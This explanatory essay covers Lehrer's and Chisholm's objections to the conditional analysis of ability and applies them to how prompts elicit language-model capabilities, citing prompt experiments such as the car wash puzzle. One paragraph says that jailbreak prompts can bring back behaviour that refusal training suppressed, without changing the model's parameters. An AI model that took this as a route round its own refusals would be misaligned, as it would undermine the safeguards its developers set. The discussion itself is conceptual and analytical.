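# Lehrer's and Chisholm's objections to the conditional analysis of ability, and how reachable a language model's eliciting prompts are

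## What the conditional analysis of ability says, and how language models are prompted

The conditional analysis of ability is the theory, in the philosophy of action, that an agent can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. For example, someone can swim if and only if they would swim if they tried. Philosophers discuss it mainly in the debate over free will, where it matters a great deal whether people who did one thing could have done another. In the 1960s, two American philosophers, Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm, raised objections that many of their colleagues considered fatal. Lehrer pointed out that a person with a pathological aversion to red candy might be unable to try to take a piece, even though he would take one if he tried. According to Chisholm, a defender who adds "and he can try" has used the word "can" again and must explain that use too.

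Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text, and how well they do a task depends heavily on how the request is worded. Companies and governments want to know what these models can do. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) answers with a version of the conditional analysis, which has the same problem about trying as earlier versions.

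### From choosing to trying

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed the classic version of the conditional analysis in 1912, on which a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, if and only if they would do it if they chose to. David Hume had come close in 1748, when he described liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines.

Part of the appeal of the conditional analysis is that it accounts for abilities that aren't being used, as most aren't most of the time. Someone sitting still can raise her arm, and the conditional offers an account of what makes this true without using the word "can". The analysis also fits ordinary judgment rather well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) observes that the actions of which the conditional is true roughly match the actions people can perform, so even someone who rejects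 the analysis has to explain why it comes so near the truth.

The conditional analysis mattered more for what it implied about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and Anna stayed on the sofa this morning, then the past and the laws fixed that she would stay there. But "if she had tried to go for a walk, she would have gone" is about what would have happened if things had started differently, and determinism doesn't make it false. So if "she could have gone for a walk" means only that, Anna could have done otherwise even in a deterministic world. The view that free will is possible in such a world is called compatibilism.

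The conditional analysis does little to prove compatibilism because, as Peter van Inwagen complained in 1983, it is simply the compatibilist's central premise and needs its own defense. Anyone with an argument that determinism rules out doing otherwise already has an argument against the analysis. Lehrer's objection is more awkward for compatibilists because it assumes nothing about determinism.

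Moore's word "choose" did not last. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, lists what went wrong with it. People do many things without any prior choice, a deliberate choice can spoil a highly skilled performance, and people sometimes choose to do what they are able to do and fail anyway. Philosophers went through "will", "want", "wish" and "intend", and by the early 1960s several of them, among them Patrick Nowell-Smith and Bruce Aune, had settled on "try". That gives the standard form:

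S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

Moore's successors replaced "choose" with "try" because choosing is a mental event that comes before an action, so an analysis based on it inherits every dispute about which mental events precede which actions. They mostly understood trying as part of the action rather than a separate event. On Brian O'Shaughnessy's 1973 account, which is typical, trying to do something means intentionally doing whatever one thinks is needed to do it, given favorable conditions. Someone who tries to open a jar, for example, is already twisting the lid. The new analysis was also broader in aim, since Moore had meant to explain only the kind of ability at stake in free will, while his successors wanted to cover every kind.

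### Two claims, and the closest world

The phrase "if and only if" joins two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. The first is that the conditional is *necessary* for ability, meaning that anyone who can do a thing would do it if they tried. The second is that the conditional is *sufficient* for ability, meaning that anyone who would do a thing if they tried is able to do it.

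A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a problem for the claim that the conditional is necessary for ability. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have sunk the putt if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability to sink putts like that. Chisholm offered another case, which is controversial, of things people can do but, he thought, cannot *try* to do, such as closing their eyes.

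In their famous objections, Lehrer and Chisholm argue that the conditional is not sufficient for ability. They grant that the agent would succeed if she tried, but deny that it follows that she can. A defender of the analysis who fully answered the golfer objection would still have to answer both of theirs.

The usual answer to the golfer relies on a distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet has the *specific* ability to serve. If she is miles from the nearest court with no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the *general* ability to serve. Kittle takes another example from Ann Whittle, in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair while a child is drowning in the lake in front of him. It is true that Ben can swim, but he is excused because it is also true that he cannot save the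 child.

With this distinction, a defender can concede that the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt at that moment and still hold that she had the general ability to sink putts of that sort. This works only if the conditional is about specific ability, which leaves general ability without an analysis. Romy Jaster's 2020 alternative drops the single conditional. It makes ability depend on whether the agent succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to act, so one missed putt is only weak evidence that the golfer lacks the ability.

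Much of the early literature had no precise way to tell whether "if she tried, she would" is true when she does not try. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 provided one using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. On this approach, the conditional is true if she succeeds in the world where she tries that is otherwise most like the actual world.

The player at the service line happens to let the ball drop, but in the closest world in which she tries to serve, she has the same arm, training and racquet, and she serves. The conditional is therefore true of her. It is false of the player miles from the court, because she still has no racquet in the closest world in which she tries. This is why the conditional is most naturally read as an account of specific ability.

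This procedure considers a world in which the agent tries, whatever prevented her from trying in the actual one. If what prevented her from trying also made her unable to act, the procedure removes the disability before testing for the ability.

### From prompt to output

A language model is at bottom a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Text goes in as a list of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any such list the function returns a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

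p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "walk" with a score of 3 and "drive" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 88% and 12%. At 0.7 they are 95% and 5%, and at 2 they are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the highest-scoring token, leaving less for the others.

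A sampling procedure then picks a token. The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token, while others draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the list, and the function runs again on the longer list, repeating until the answer is complete. Each token the model produces therefore affects later ones. With random draws, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

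It is hard to say what a language model "can" do, because it has some probability of producing nearly any text. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and draws every token at random from the vocabulary. UNIFORM could by chance give any answer that a language model gives, but nobody would say it has the ability to do arithmetic. Having an ability requires reliable success over many instances of a task.

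Harding and Sharadin call one such instance a *query*. If the task is to add two-digit numbers, the pair (23, 34) is a query, and 57 is the correct answer. A model can't process a query until somebody turns it into a *prompt*, the text that the model receives. The same query can be worded in many ways, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The wording is one of the test's *background conditions*, Harding and Sharadin's term for everything besides the model and the query. These conditions also include the temperature, the sampling procedure, any instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message, and any filter that blocks certain outputs.

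Harding and Sharadin admit that the line between the model and its background conditions is largely a matter of convention. They count only the core function as the model, so a version of the distinction between general and specific abilities reappears. Suppose a company's filter catches every piece of hate speech before it reaches the user. The filter affects the model roughly as the ropes affect Ben. The model keeps its general ability to produce hate speech but lacks the ability as deployed.

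*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's parameters, so Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a second model that scores outputs, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. *Refusal training*, often done by this method, makes a model decline certain requests. Afterwards, the model is far more likely to refuse than to comply when a user asks for hate speech, for example.

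Harding and Sharadin think that this kind of fine-tuning leaves most abilities in place. It changes the parameters little compared with the training that came before, and the usual algorithms penalize large departures from the original model's outputs. A little more fine-tuning easily undoes the effect. "Jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, can bring the behavior back without any change to the parameters, which makes them the most striking evidence. But if the prompt itself supplied what was missing, the jailbreak does not settle whether the model still had the ability.

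### One question, two prompts

The same sensitivity to wording also appears with harmless requests that models don't refuse. In a puzzle that spread from the social network Mastodon, a user who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but chatbots repeatedly recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes such answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, and attributes them to the stated distance outweighing the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash.

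Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with the distance set at 100 meters. Jo ran each version of the prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, because always taking the most probable token would have pushed the results toward all or nothing. Neither the bare question nor telling the model that it was an expert advisor produced any correct answers. When Jo added an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result (a framework people use to prepare for job interviews) before answering, 17 of the 20 answers were correct.

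Jo's results count against the simplest form of the suspicion that the longer prompt gave away the answer. In another version Jo left out the framework and added facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, and only 6 of 20 answers were correct. The framework contained no facts about the car, but it made the model write down the purpose of the trip first. With the framework, the line headed "task" was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the 3 wrong ones. Since each token depends on those before it, a line about getting the car to the car wash makes "drive" the natural continuation.

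This was a small pilot by one independent researcher, with one question and one model. A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports a perfect score over 100 trials with the framework alone. When the framework was placed inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the scores were 0 of 20 and 6 of 20. So an *eliciting prompt*, one that reliably brings out a performance, can stop doing so when somebody adds text around it.

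One can argue that Sonnet 4.5 could answer the car wash question, because it reliably gave the right answer without being told anything new about the car. But the whole difficulty was noticing what the trip is for, and the person who wrote the framework had arranged for the model to notice, so one can also argue that it could not. This is a mild case, because a user who replied by asking how the car would get washed if they walked there nearly always got a correction, although Jo concedes that the question is leading. Other eliciting prompts are much further from anything a user would write, and some are strings of gibberish found by automatic search. A model that needs one of these would perform the task if it received the right prompt, much as Lehrer's man would take the candy if he tried. Does a performance that only an unusual prompt brings out show that the model has an ability?

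## Lehrer's objection: an agent who would succeed but cannot try

Lehrer argued in "Cans without Ifs" (1968) that "he would do it if he tried" can be true of a man who cannot do it. He was objecting to Moore's version of the conditional analysis, which is stated in terms of choosing. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) write that the conditional analysis was popular among analytic philosophers with naturalist leanings until J. L. Austin and then Lehrer exposed its flaws.

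### The red candy argument

Lehrer imagines that someone offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to the red balls, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, so he doesn't choose to take one. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it. But he writes, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "not so choosing, I am utterly unable to touch one".

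His argument needs three premises:

1. If the conditional analysis is true, nobody who would take a red candy if he chose to is unable to take one.
2. It is consistent to suppose that Lehrer would take a red candy if he chose to, that he does not choose to, and that he is unable to take one as long as he does not choose to.
3. If he does not choose to take one, and is unable to take one as long as he does not choose to, then he is unable to take one.

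Someone could therefore be unable to take a candy even though he would take one if he chose to, so the conditional analysis is false.

Moore's followers hold that the conditional is sufficient for ability, so they can hardly deny that their view rules such a person out. The argument therefore depends on whether Lehrer's story is consistent. It seems to be, because "he would take one if he chose to" is about a situation in which he chooses to take one, while "he is unable to take one" is about his actual situation.

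Lehrer's patient can be imaginary, because the conditional analysis is meant to say what it is to be able to do something, and so has to hold in every case that anyone can coherently describe. Suppose someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone. A coherent description of a married man who lives alone would refute the definition, even if no such man existed. Likewise, a defender of the conditional analysis can't answer Lehrer by pointing out that real people with severe aversions would probably flinch or faint if they somehow chose to reach into the bowl. The defender has to show that the story contradicts itself, and can't assume the conditional analysis in doing so, since that is the view in dispute.

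Later writers restate Lehrer's case in terms of trying. In Kittle's version, Larry would have taken a red candy if he had tried, but because of his pathology he is unable to try. This version needs the further assumption that Larry can take a red candy only by trying to. Lehrer stipulates that the agent is unable to touch the candy, whereas the restated argument has to infer that Larry cannot take one from the fact that he cannot try. Without the further assumption, that inference fails, because Larry might, for example, pick up a red candy in a dark room, believing it was green. Kittle points out that the example's author can stipulate that nothing like this is possible.

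Changing the verb again doesn't help much. In 1973, Donald Davidson proposed that the conditional should start from the agent's beliefs and desires, because "Can he do it?" is a sensible question about a choice but not about a belief or a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a man with Lehrer's aversion may be incapable of *wanting* a red candy. Then he can't eat one, even though he would if he had the right desire.

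### A countermodel

Possible worlds offer a way to check that the story hangs together. A *countermodel* to the conditional analysis is a description of some worlds, and of how similar they are to the actual one, on which the conditional is true although the agent lacks the ability. Three worlds are more than enough:

| World | Does Larry have the aversion? | Does he try to take a red candy? | Does he take one? |
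|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | Yes | No | No |
| The closest world with an attempt | No | Yes | Yes |
| A more distant world, where the bowl has a locked lid | No | Yes | No |

Larry doesn't try in any of these worlds while he still has the aversion, because it blocks every attempt. So if we suppose that he tries, we must also suppose that the aversion is gone. Kearl and Wallace make the same point in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* about a woman called Mary. The closest world in which she tries to take the candy is one where something has relieved her of her phobia.

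Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 3*, a handout for a seminar on ability at New York University, gives Stalnaker's rule for conditionals as follows:

"If A, then B" is true at world w if and only if B is true at f(A, w), or A is impossible.

Here f(A, w) is the world closest to w in which A is true. Let A be "Larry tries to take a red candy" and B be "Larry takes one". In the closest world where he tries, he has lost the aversion and little else is different. His arm works and the bowl is in reach, so he takes a candy. The conditional "if A, then B" is therefore true in the actual world, even though he can't take one there. The world with the locked lid doesn't affect this result, because it differs from the actual world in both the lid and the aversion, and so is not the closest.

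A defender could argue that in the closest world where Larry tries to take the candy, he may still have a weaker aversion, mild enough to let him start reaching, and then recoil. If so, the conditional is false and the analysis correctly implies that he can't take the candy. But this shows only that some people with aversions are not counterexamples, and Lehrer can instead describe a man whose only difficulty is getting started.

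Stalnaker's rule also leaves open whether Larry is able to take the candy in the actual world. It is a judgment about the case that he isn't, and someone could reject it on the ground that nothing is wrong with Larry's arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that our ordinary notion of ability has psychological requirements as well as physical ones, so my mind can make me unable to do something just as a locked door can.

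The last clause of the rule, "or A is impossible", has an odd consequence. Suppose Larry's aversion were so deep that he didn't try to take a red candy in any possible world. "If he tried, he would take one" would then be *vacuously* (automatically) true, and so would "if he tried, he would fail". The conditional analysis would imply that Larry can take the candy because he could not possibly try. Some philosophers avoid this result by rejecting the rule for impossible suppositions. The original problem would remain, because phobias are curable and there are many possible worlds in which a phobic person tries.

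### The conditional fallacy

Ben, the swimmer tied to a chair, is still tied up in the closest world in which he tries to save the drowning child, because he can strain against the ropes without loosening them. He fails, so the conditional is false and the analysis correctly implies that he can't save the child. Larry's aversion, however, keeps him from trying at all. Supposing that he tries removes the aversion, so the conditional describes what he would do without it. The conditional analysis therefore handles obstacles to success well, but not obstacles to trying.

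Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. Roughly, philosophers commit the *conditional fallacy* when they analyze a statement in terms of what would happen if some condition held, and overlook that meeting the condition would change whether the statement is true. Suppose someone holds that you ought to believe whatever you would believe if you were perfectly informed. You would then believe that you were perfectly informed, but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe this now, when it is false.

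Shope drew his examples from ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good", and from the theory of knowledge, including work by Lehrer and Chisholm. But his description also fits the red candy case well. The statement under analysis is "Larry can take a red candy", and the condition is that Larry tries. The statement is false, but it would be true if he tried.

The same problem arises for things that have no minds. The philosopher C. B. Martin objected to defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck, because something might change the glass at the moment of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fragile crystal glass that wouldn't break if struck, because it would turn to steel just before the blow. Philosophers call such a mechanism a *fink*. Larry is more like a steel cup that would turn to crystal just before a blow. The cup would break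 if struck, but nobody would call it fragile as it stands.

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), which cites Shope's article alongside Martin's, starts from the observation that dispositions come and go and that people can make them do so. A glassblower anneals a new joint to make it less fragile. Abilities come and go too, which explains what goes wrong in Larry's case. Whether Larry would take a candy if he tried depends on the abilities he would have when he tried, but the question was about the abilities he has now.

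### Comas, phobias, dislikes and weak wills

A *Lehrer case* is one in which "she would do it if she tried" is true but the agent can't do it, because she cannot try. The clearest example is an agent in a coma. Mandelkern gives a similar example, Louise, who is in a vegetative state and can't sit up. She would sit up if she tried, since she would try only if she were no longer in that state. Louise's inability to try is much harder to doubt than Larry's, because trying to do anything takes a kind of consciousness that she lacks.

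If Louise had been in bed for ten years, her muscles would have wasted, and she might wake, try to sit up and fail. The conditional would then be false, and the analysis would give the right answer. A better Lehrer case is one in which she lost consciousness an hour ago and would be perfectly fit if she woke.

Severe phobias are only sometimes Lehrer cases. One person with a phobia of spiders reaches for the spider and snatches her hand back every time. She can try, but she fails, so the conditional is false of her. Another picks the spider up, shaking and in tears, so she is able to do it. Someone with a phobia is in Larry's position only if it stops her from even trying and she would succeed if she tried.

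People don't always know which of these they are. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that someone could be reasonably unsure whether she has arachnophobia. Kearl and Wallace give a stronger case, that of Mari, whose well-meaning therapist has misled her into thinking that she has no special aversion to red candy. She could reasonably decide to take a piece and expect no trouble, but she is as unable to try as Mary is. Kearl and Wallace use the case against a proposal that ties ability to practical availability, meaning what an agent could reasonably decide to do. The case also shows that a sincere "I could if I wanted to" doesn't rule out a Lehrer case.

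A sincere "I can't" doesn't establish an inability either. In Mandelkern's example, John turns down a film by saying that he can't go tonight because he is going to dinner. He would get to the film if he tried, and nothing stops him from trying. Ordinary strong dislike is similar. Someone who loathes licorice may say "I can't eat that", but if she would swallow a piece to avoid offending her host, she is probably unwilling rather than unable. The conditional is true of her, and so is the claim that she can eat licorice, so the analysis gets her case right.

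A weak-willed person does one thing while judging that another would be better. Tom, for example, thinks he should go to bed but watches another episode. On the usual understanding, he could have tried to go to bed but didn't, so his case is like the licorice one. If he couldn't have tried, he acted from compulsion rather than weakness of will, and his is a Lehrer case provided that he would have got to bed if he had tried. If instead he tries to turn the television off every night and gives in, that conditional is false and his is not a Lehrer case.

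It can be hard to tell weakness from compulsion, or dislike from phobia, from the outside. A natural test is to raise the stakes. If Tom would leap up at the sound of a smoke alarm, it seems he could have left the sofa all along. This is decent evidence in everyday cases, but the test is another conditional and has the same flaw as the conditional analysis. The alarm might give Tom something he lacked while he was watching, just as losing the aversion would give Larry something he lacks. If a phobic father picks up a spider to get it away from his baby, that doesn't clearly show he could have picked it up the day before.

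### Doing something, but not by trying

Some agents can also do something even though they *wouldn't* do it if they tried. Mandelkern takes an example from Peter Vranas in which David can breathe normally, but not when he tries to, because trying disrupts his breathing. Kearl and Wallace mention the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who had the "yips", a sudden failure at a movement the player mastered long ago. Thinking about how to do such things can interfere with doing them.

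Like the golfer's missed putt, these cases count against the claim that the conditional is *necessary* for ability. Shope's diagnosis covers both David and Larry, since David would lose his ability by trying, and Larry would have an ability he now lacks if he tried. David's case is therefore closer to that of the crystal glass that turns to steel. In his late notes on ability, Lewis called cases like David's finked abilities and used them to argue against the conditional analysis.

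David is the weaker of the two counterexamples. Mandelkern grants that *attentively* trying to breathe normally can disrupt one's breathing, but suggests that David might also count as trying if he did something else that resulted in normal breathing. If he plays the piano to stop thinking about his breath, he is arguably trying to breathe normally, and he succeeds.

If an agent can act without trying, that also raises some doubt about Lehrer cases. Louise can't try to do anything, yet she breathes. Breathing may not be an action in the full sense, but it shows why "she cannot try" doesn't by itself entail "she cannot do it". For the same reason, the trying version of the candy case has to stipulate that Larry has no other way to end up with a red candy.

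Fixing the analysis for David does not fix it for Larry. Chisholm suggested in 1964 that what the agent tries to do need not be the thing she is able to do. On this version, David can breathe normally because there is something, such as playing the piano, that would get him breathing normally if he tried it. This makes the analysis easier to satisfy, but Larry already satisfied it. To exclude him, a defender has to add a condition that he fails.

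## Replies to Lehrer's objection

There are five main replies to Lehrer. Defenders of the conditional analysis can add a condition that Larry doesn't meet, insist that he is able to take the candy, limit the analysis to bodily actions, or hold his aversion fixed when they evaluate the conditional. The fifth reply, which Lehrer himself came to favor, gives up the conditional and treats ability as a kind of possibility.

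### He can take it but won't

The boldest reply is to accept the conditional analysis's implication that Larry can take a red candy and simply won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Rogers Albritton with suggesting a more careful version in 1985, which distinguishes psychological from non-psychological ability. On this version, Larry lacks the psychological ability to take a red candy but has the non-psychological one, and the conditional analysis applies only to non-psychological ability.

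This reply saves the conditional analysis by narrowing what it covers. Moore wanted to know whether people could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for free will, and that kind of ability seems to depend partly on the person's mind. Suppose a toddler has picked up a red candy and may choke on it, and Larry's aversion keeps him from even trying to take it from her. We would excuse him, much as we excuse Ben, who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. It would be hard to explain why we excuse Larry if he had the ability that matters.

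A weaker denial of Larry's inability is that he has lost only the specific ability to take red candies and kept the general one, as Ben keeps his general ability to swim. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, hold that a phobic person lacks both. They take general abilities to concern what someone can do across a large range of circumstances, and Larry has his aversion in almost all of them, whereas Ben only needs to be free of the ropes to swim.

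The distinction works much better for a case that Randolph Clarke described in 2009. Bob intends to wave to Cathy, but a momentary neural glitch makes it impossible for him to try. He would have waved if he had managed to try. Bob surely keeps his general ability to wave, but at that moment he lacks the specific ability. The conditional is still true of him, so its truth isn't sufficient for specific ability.

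A defender could reply that the conditional analysis is about general ability. That reply is incompatible with the usual answer to the case of the golfer who misses her putt, which is that the analysis is about specific ability.

Since 2004, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have revived something close to the conditional analysis. They hold that an ability is a disposition, or a bundle of dispositions, to do something when one tries. A disposition is a standing tendency, such as fragility. Larry seems to have the right disposition, because the mechanisms that would carry out his attempt work properly.

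Fara avoids this result by holding that a thing has no disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. On his view, a rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped, and someone who cannot try has no disposition to succeed when she tries. Clarke objected that the nail shouldn't affect whether the ball is bouncy.

Vihvelin answers both yes and no, depending on the conversation. As Vetter and Jaster apply her answer to a woman in a coma, we can sometimes say that she is able to raise her arm but unable to try. In other conversations we say that she can't raise it, because she lacks further dispositions involved in choosing for reasons. Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem, since the coma might leave those further dispositions intact too and only prevent anything from triggering them. They conclude that a disposition can survive without ever having a chance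 to operate, but that ability, in at least one important sense, requires being able to initiate the action, which is the one thing Larry can't do.

### Treating choice separately

Limiting the conditional analysis to bodily action works best with Moore's original verb, "choose". In *Ifs and Cans -II*, Pears (1972) traced Lehrer's objection to Moore's assumption that choosing is not what Pears calls an "S-factor". Lehrer's point is that it might conceivably be one.

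Applied to Larry, the thought is roughly that Moore treats a choice as putting an ability to use, not as one of the facts that the ability depends on. Turning the key is a fair test of whether a car can start, because turning it doesn't give the car a working engine. But Lehrer's man is unable to touch the candy as long as he doesn't choose to, so choosing would give him part of the ability that the test was meant to detect.

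Kittle explains how a follower of Moore could respond. Because choosing is a distinctive type of action, the follower can use the conditional to analyze the ability to do anything except choose, and add that the agent must also be able to choose to do it. The follower then needs a separate account of the ability to choose. Since Larry can't choose to take a red candy, this version correctly implies that he can't take one. Kittle considers the loss of generality a drawback, but not enough to defeat the analysis.

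However, this reply relies heavily on the separate account of choice. Larry and someone who merely dislikes red candy would both take a piece if they chose to, so only that account, which is still missing, can distinguish them. Whether the theory supports compatibilism also depends on it. If people can choose otherwise only when nothing has determined their choice, then in a deterministic world nobody could have taken a candy that they left in the bowl, even if they were physically able to take it. The reply therefore saves the conditional analysis for bodily action but does little to settle the dispute about free will.

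Defenders who switched from "choose" to "try" can't respond the same way. Most of them equate trying with acting, so they have no special kind of action to set aside.

### Holding the aversion fixed

Lehrer's objection works because the conditional takes us to a world where Larry has lost his aversion. A natural response is to require that he keep it. What this does to the conditional depends on how completely the aversion rules out trying:

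| What we suppose | "If he tried, he would take one" | Does the analysis imply that he can? |
|---|---|---|
| He tries, and the aversion goes | True | Yes |
| He tries, and a milder aversion makes him recoil | False | No |
| The aversion stays, and no attempt is possible | Vacuously true | Yes |
| The aversion stays, no attempt is possible, and the analysis also requires a possible attempt | Vacuously true | No |

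Larry, the man in Lehrer's example, never starts to take the candy, so his case differs from that of someone who reaches for it and then recoils. If his aversion stays at full strength, there is no world in which he tries, so the conditional is vacuously true and he counts as able to take the candy. To avoid this result, a defender has to require that there be some world in which Larry tries while still having the aversion. Larry fails this requirement, but the requirement is a claim about what is possible, and it settles his case without the conditional.

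Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, develop a detailed version of this reply. They hold fixed what they call the agent's *personality frame*, which includes her stable character traits, her skills, her most basic desires, and her desires about which desires to act on. On their account, an agent in a deterministic world could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in some possible world with the same laws of nature, the same personality frame and the same outside circumstances influencing her action. Only her less essential desires may differ, along with the earlier history that produced the difference.

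Phobias are part of the personality frame, so Larry doesn't take a red candy in any of these worlds, and the account implies that he can't take one. The account also gives the right result for people in comas, because they have no personality frame.

Sekatskaya and Schurz consider the objection that a distraction might make Larry forget his phobia. But a distraction would change the outside circumstances, which their account doesn't allow. They also deny that a competing desire could outweigh the phobia, because the point of using phobias in such examples is that they prevent people from forming certain desires.

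But the more of a person's psychology the frame includes, the less that person can do. Suppose a robber points a gun at Jones and Jones hands over his wallet. Sekatskaya and Schurz include Jones's desire to stay alive in his frame and conclude that he couldn't have refused, in the sense of "could" that matters for free will. They accept that people who eat and drink because they want to stay alive aren't free in doing so either. They are less comfortable saying the same of Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could not do otherwise. Daniel Dennett argued that Luther might have been telling the truth and still have been free and responsible. To allow for this, Sekatskaya and Schurz suggest that an action might also count as free when it follows from the frame.

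The analysis therefore depends on what goes into the frame. Sekatskaya and Schurz call it an empirical question whether an impulse is irresistible, like a phobia, or resistible, like an ordinary temptation. But an irresistible impulse is one that a person *can't* resist, so answering the question already requires some understanding of "can". They present their theory as a conditional analysis, arguing that conditionals are also about possible worlds. But its central claim is that there is a world of a certain kind in which the agent acts, so it comes closer to replacing the conditional than to repairing it.

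### Adding practical availability

Chisholm added a condition in 1967. On his account, it is directly in someone's power to make a thing happen only if there is something such that his undertaking it would cause that thing to happen, and there is no sufficient cause of his not undertaking it. If Larry's aversion is a sufficient cause of his not trying, this account correctly implies that taking the candy is not in his power. But the second requirement doesn't help compatibilists, because in a deterministic world there is a sufficient cause whenever someone doesn't undertake something.

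Kittle argues that Chisholm's condition is also too weak. In Kittle's example, Kasumi is deciding at 1 p.m. between a bike ride and a novel. Unknown to her, there is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone at 1:05 to say that she has won a car. The phone doesn't ring. If she had tried to confirm her details at 1:06, she would have claimed the car, and nothing beforehand made it certain that she wouldn't try. Although it was possible that she would claim the car, doing so was hardly in her power.

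A more recent version comes from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, which appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 2017. They call it the act conditional analysis:

"S can φ" is true at w if and only if there is an action ψ in A(S, c, w) such that "S φs" is true at f(S tries to ψ, w).

Here φ is the action in the ability claim, such as taking a red candy. A(S, c, w) is the set of actions *practically available* to S at world w, given the conversational context c. As in Stalnaker's rule, f picks out the closest world to w in which S tries to ψ. In words, S can φ if there is some practically available action ψ such that S would φ if S tried to ψ.

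S may be able to do one thing by trying to do another, as Chisholm suggested in 1964. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) gives the example of Susie, who is in an elevator with the wires for the second and third floors crossed. If she tried to go to the second floor, she would end up on the third. She can still get to the second floor, because she would get there if she tried to go to the third.

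The requirement of practical availability excludes Larry. According to Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, an action typically counts as practically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it, given the goal of doing the thing in question or the goal of not doing it. The second goal matters in the elevator example, where someone hoping to avoid the second floor could reasonably decide on the third. They argue that if Larry is so phobic that we can't entertain the possibility of his trying, we may well not treat taking the candy as available to him. "Larry can take a red candy" is then false, although he would take one if he tried.

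Kittle's counterexample keeps the story the same except that Larry doesn't know he has a phobia. He can therefore reasonably decide to take a red candy, but the phobia still stops him from trying. Taking one is practically available to him by the definition, and he takes one in the closest world where he tries, so the act conditional analysis implies that he can take one, when he can't. Kearl and Wallace's Mari, whose therapist has misled her about her aversion, is in the same position. Both are counterexamples because what someone can reasonably decide to do depends on her beliefs about herself, and those beliefs may be wrong about what she is able to try.

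Mandelkern and colleagues could answer that availability depends on the conversation as well as on the agent. We know about Larry's phobia, so perhaps we should not count taking the candy as available, even if he would. Their remark about what *we* can entertain suggests this answer. But then availability no longer depends on what Larry could reasonably decide, and they need to say what it does depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2025 revision, calls the theory incomplete for a similar reason: the theory doesn't explain why choosing a candy is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man.

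Mandelkern and colleagues don't claim to explain ability without presupposing it. Kittle thinks this disclaimer doesn't help. If practical availability fails to capture what it is to be able to try, there will be more counterexamples like the unnoticed phobia. If it succeeds, it could be a theory of ability by itself, and the conditional would be unnecessary.

Availability is also hard to specify in cases that don't involve phobias. Mandelkern discusses one that an anonymous reviewer proposed, in which Jim has ten buttons in front of him and doesn't know that only the seventh turns on the autopilot. There are two natural answers to how likely it is that Jim can turn it on. The answer is 10% if the only way to act is to press some button or other, and 100% if pressing each button is a separate available action, because pressing the seventh is one of them.

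But suppose the available actions are pressing one or two, pressing three or four, and so on. If Jim tried to press seven or eight, he would have an even chance of pressing seven, so the answer would be 50%, which nobody seems to accept. Mandelkern thinks the analysis can survive if it allows only the coarsest and the finest ways of dividing the actions, though he admits that this suggestion is extremely vague. The act conditional analysis keeps a conditional, but the condition meant to exclude Larry is still not fully defined.

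### Possibility in place of the conditional

Lewis in 1976 and the linguist Angelika Kratzer in 1977 explained "can" without a conditional. Kaufmann (2026) calls the possible-worlds analysis of words such as "can" and "must" the received view in linguistics. For "can", it comes to this:

"S can φ" is true at w if and only if S φs at some world that is accessible from w.

A world is accessible if it matches w in the facts that matter, and which facts matter depends on the conversation. Speakers can make them explicit with a phrase that begins "in view of". Ralph Stefan Weir's example is that, in view of the rules of chess, you can open by moving your knight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody has stolen Jane's bike. She can ride it in view of her constitution, but not in view of both her constitution and the theft. The same rule therefore covers both general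 and specific ability.

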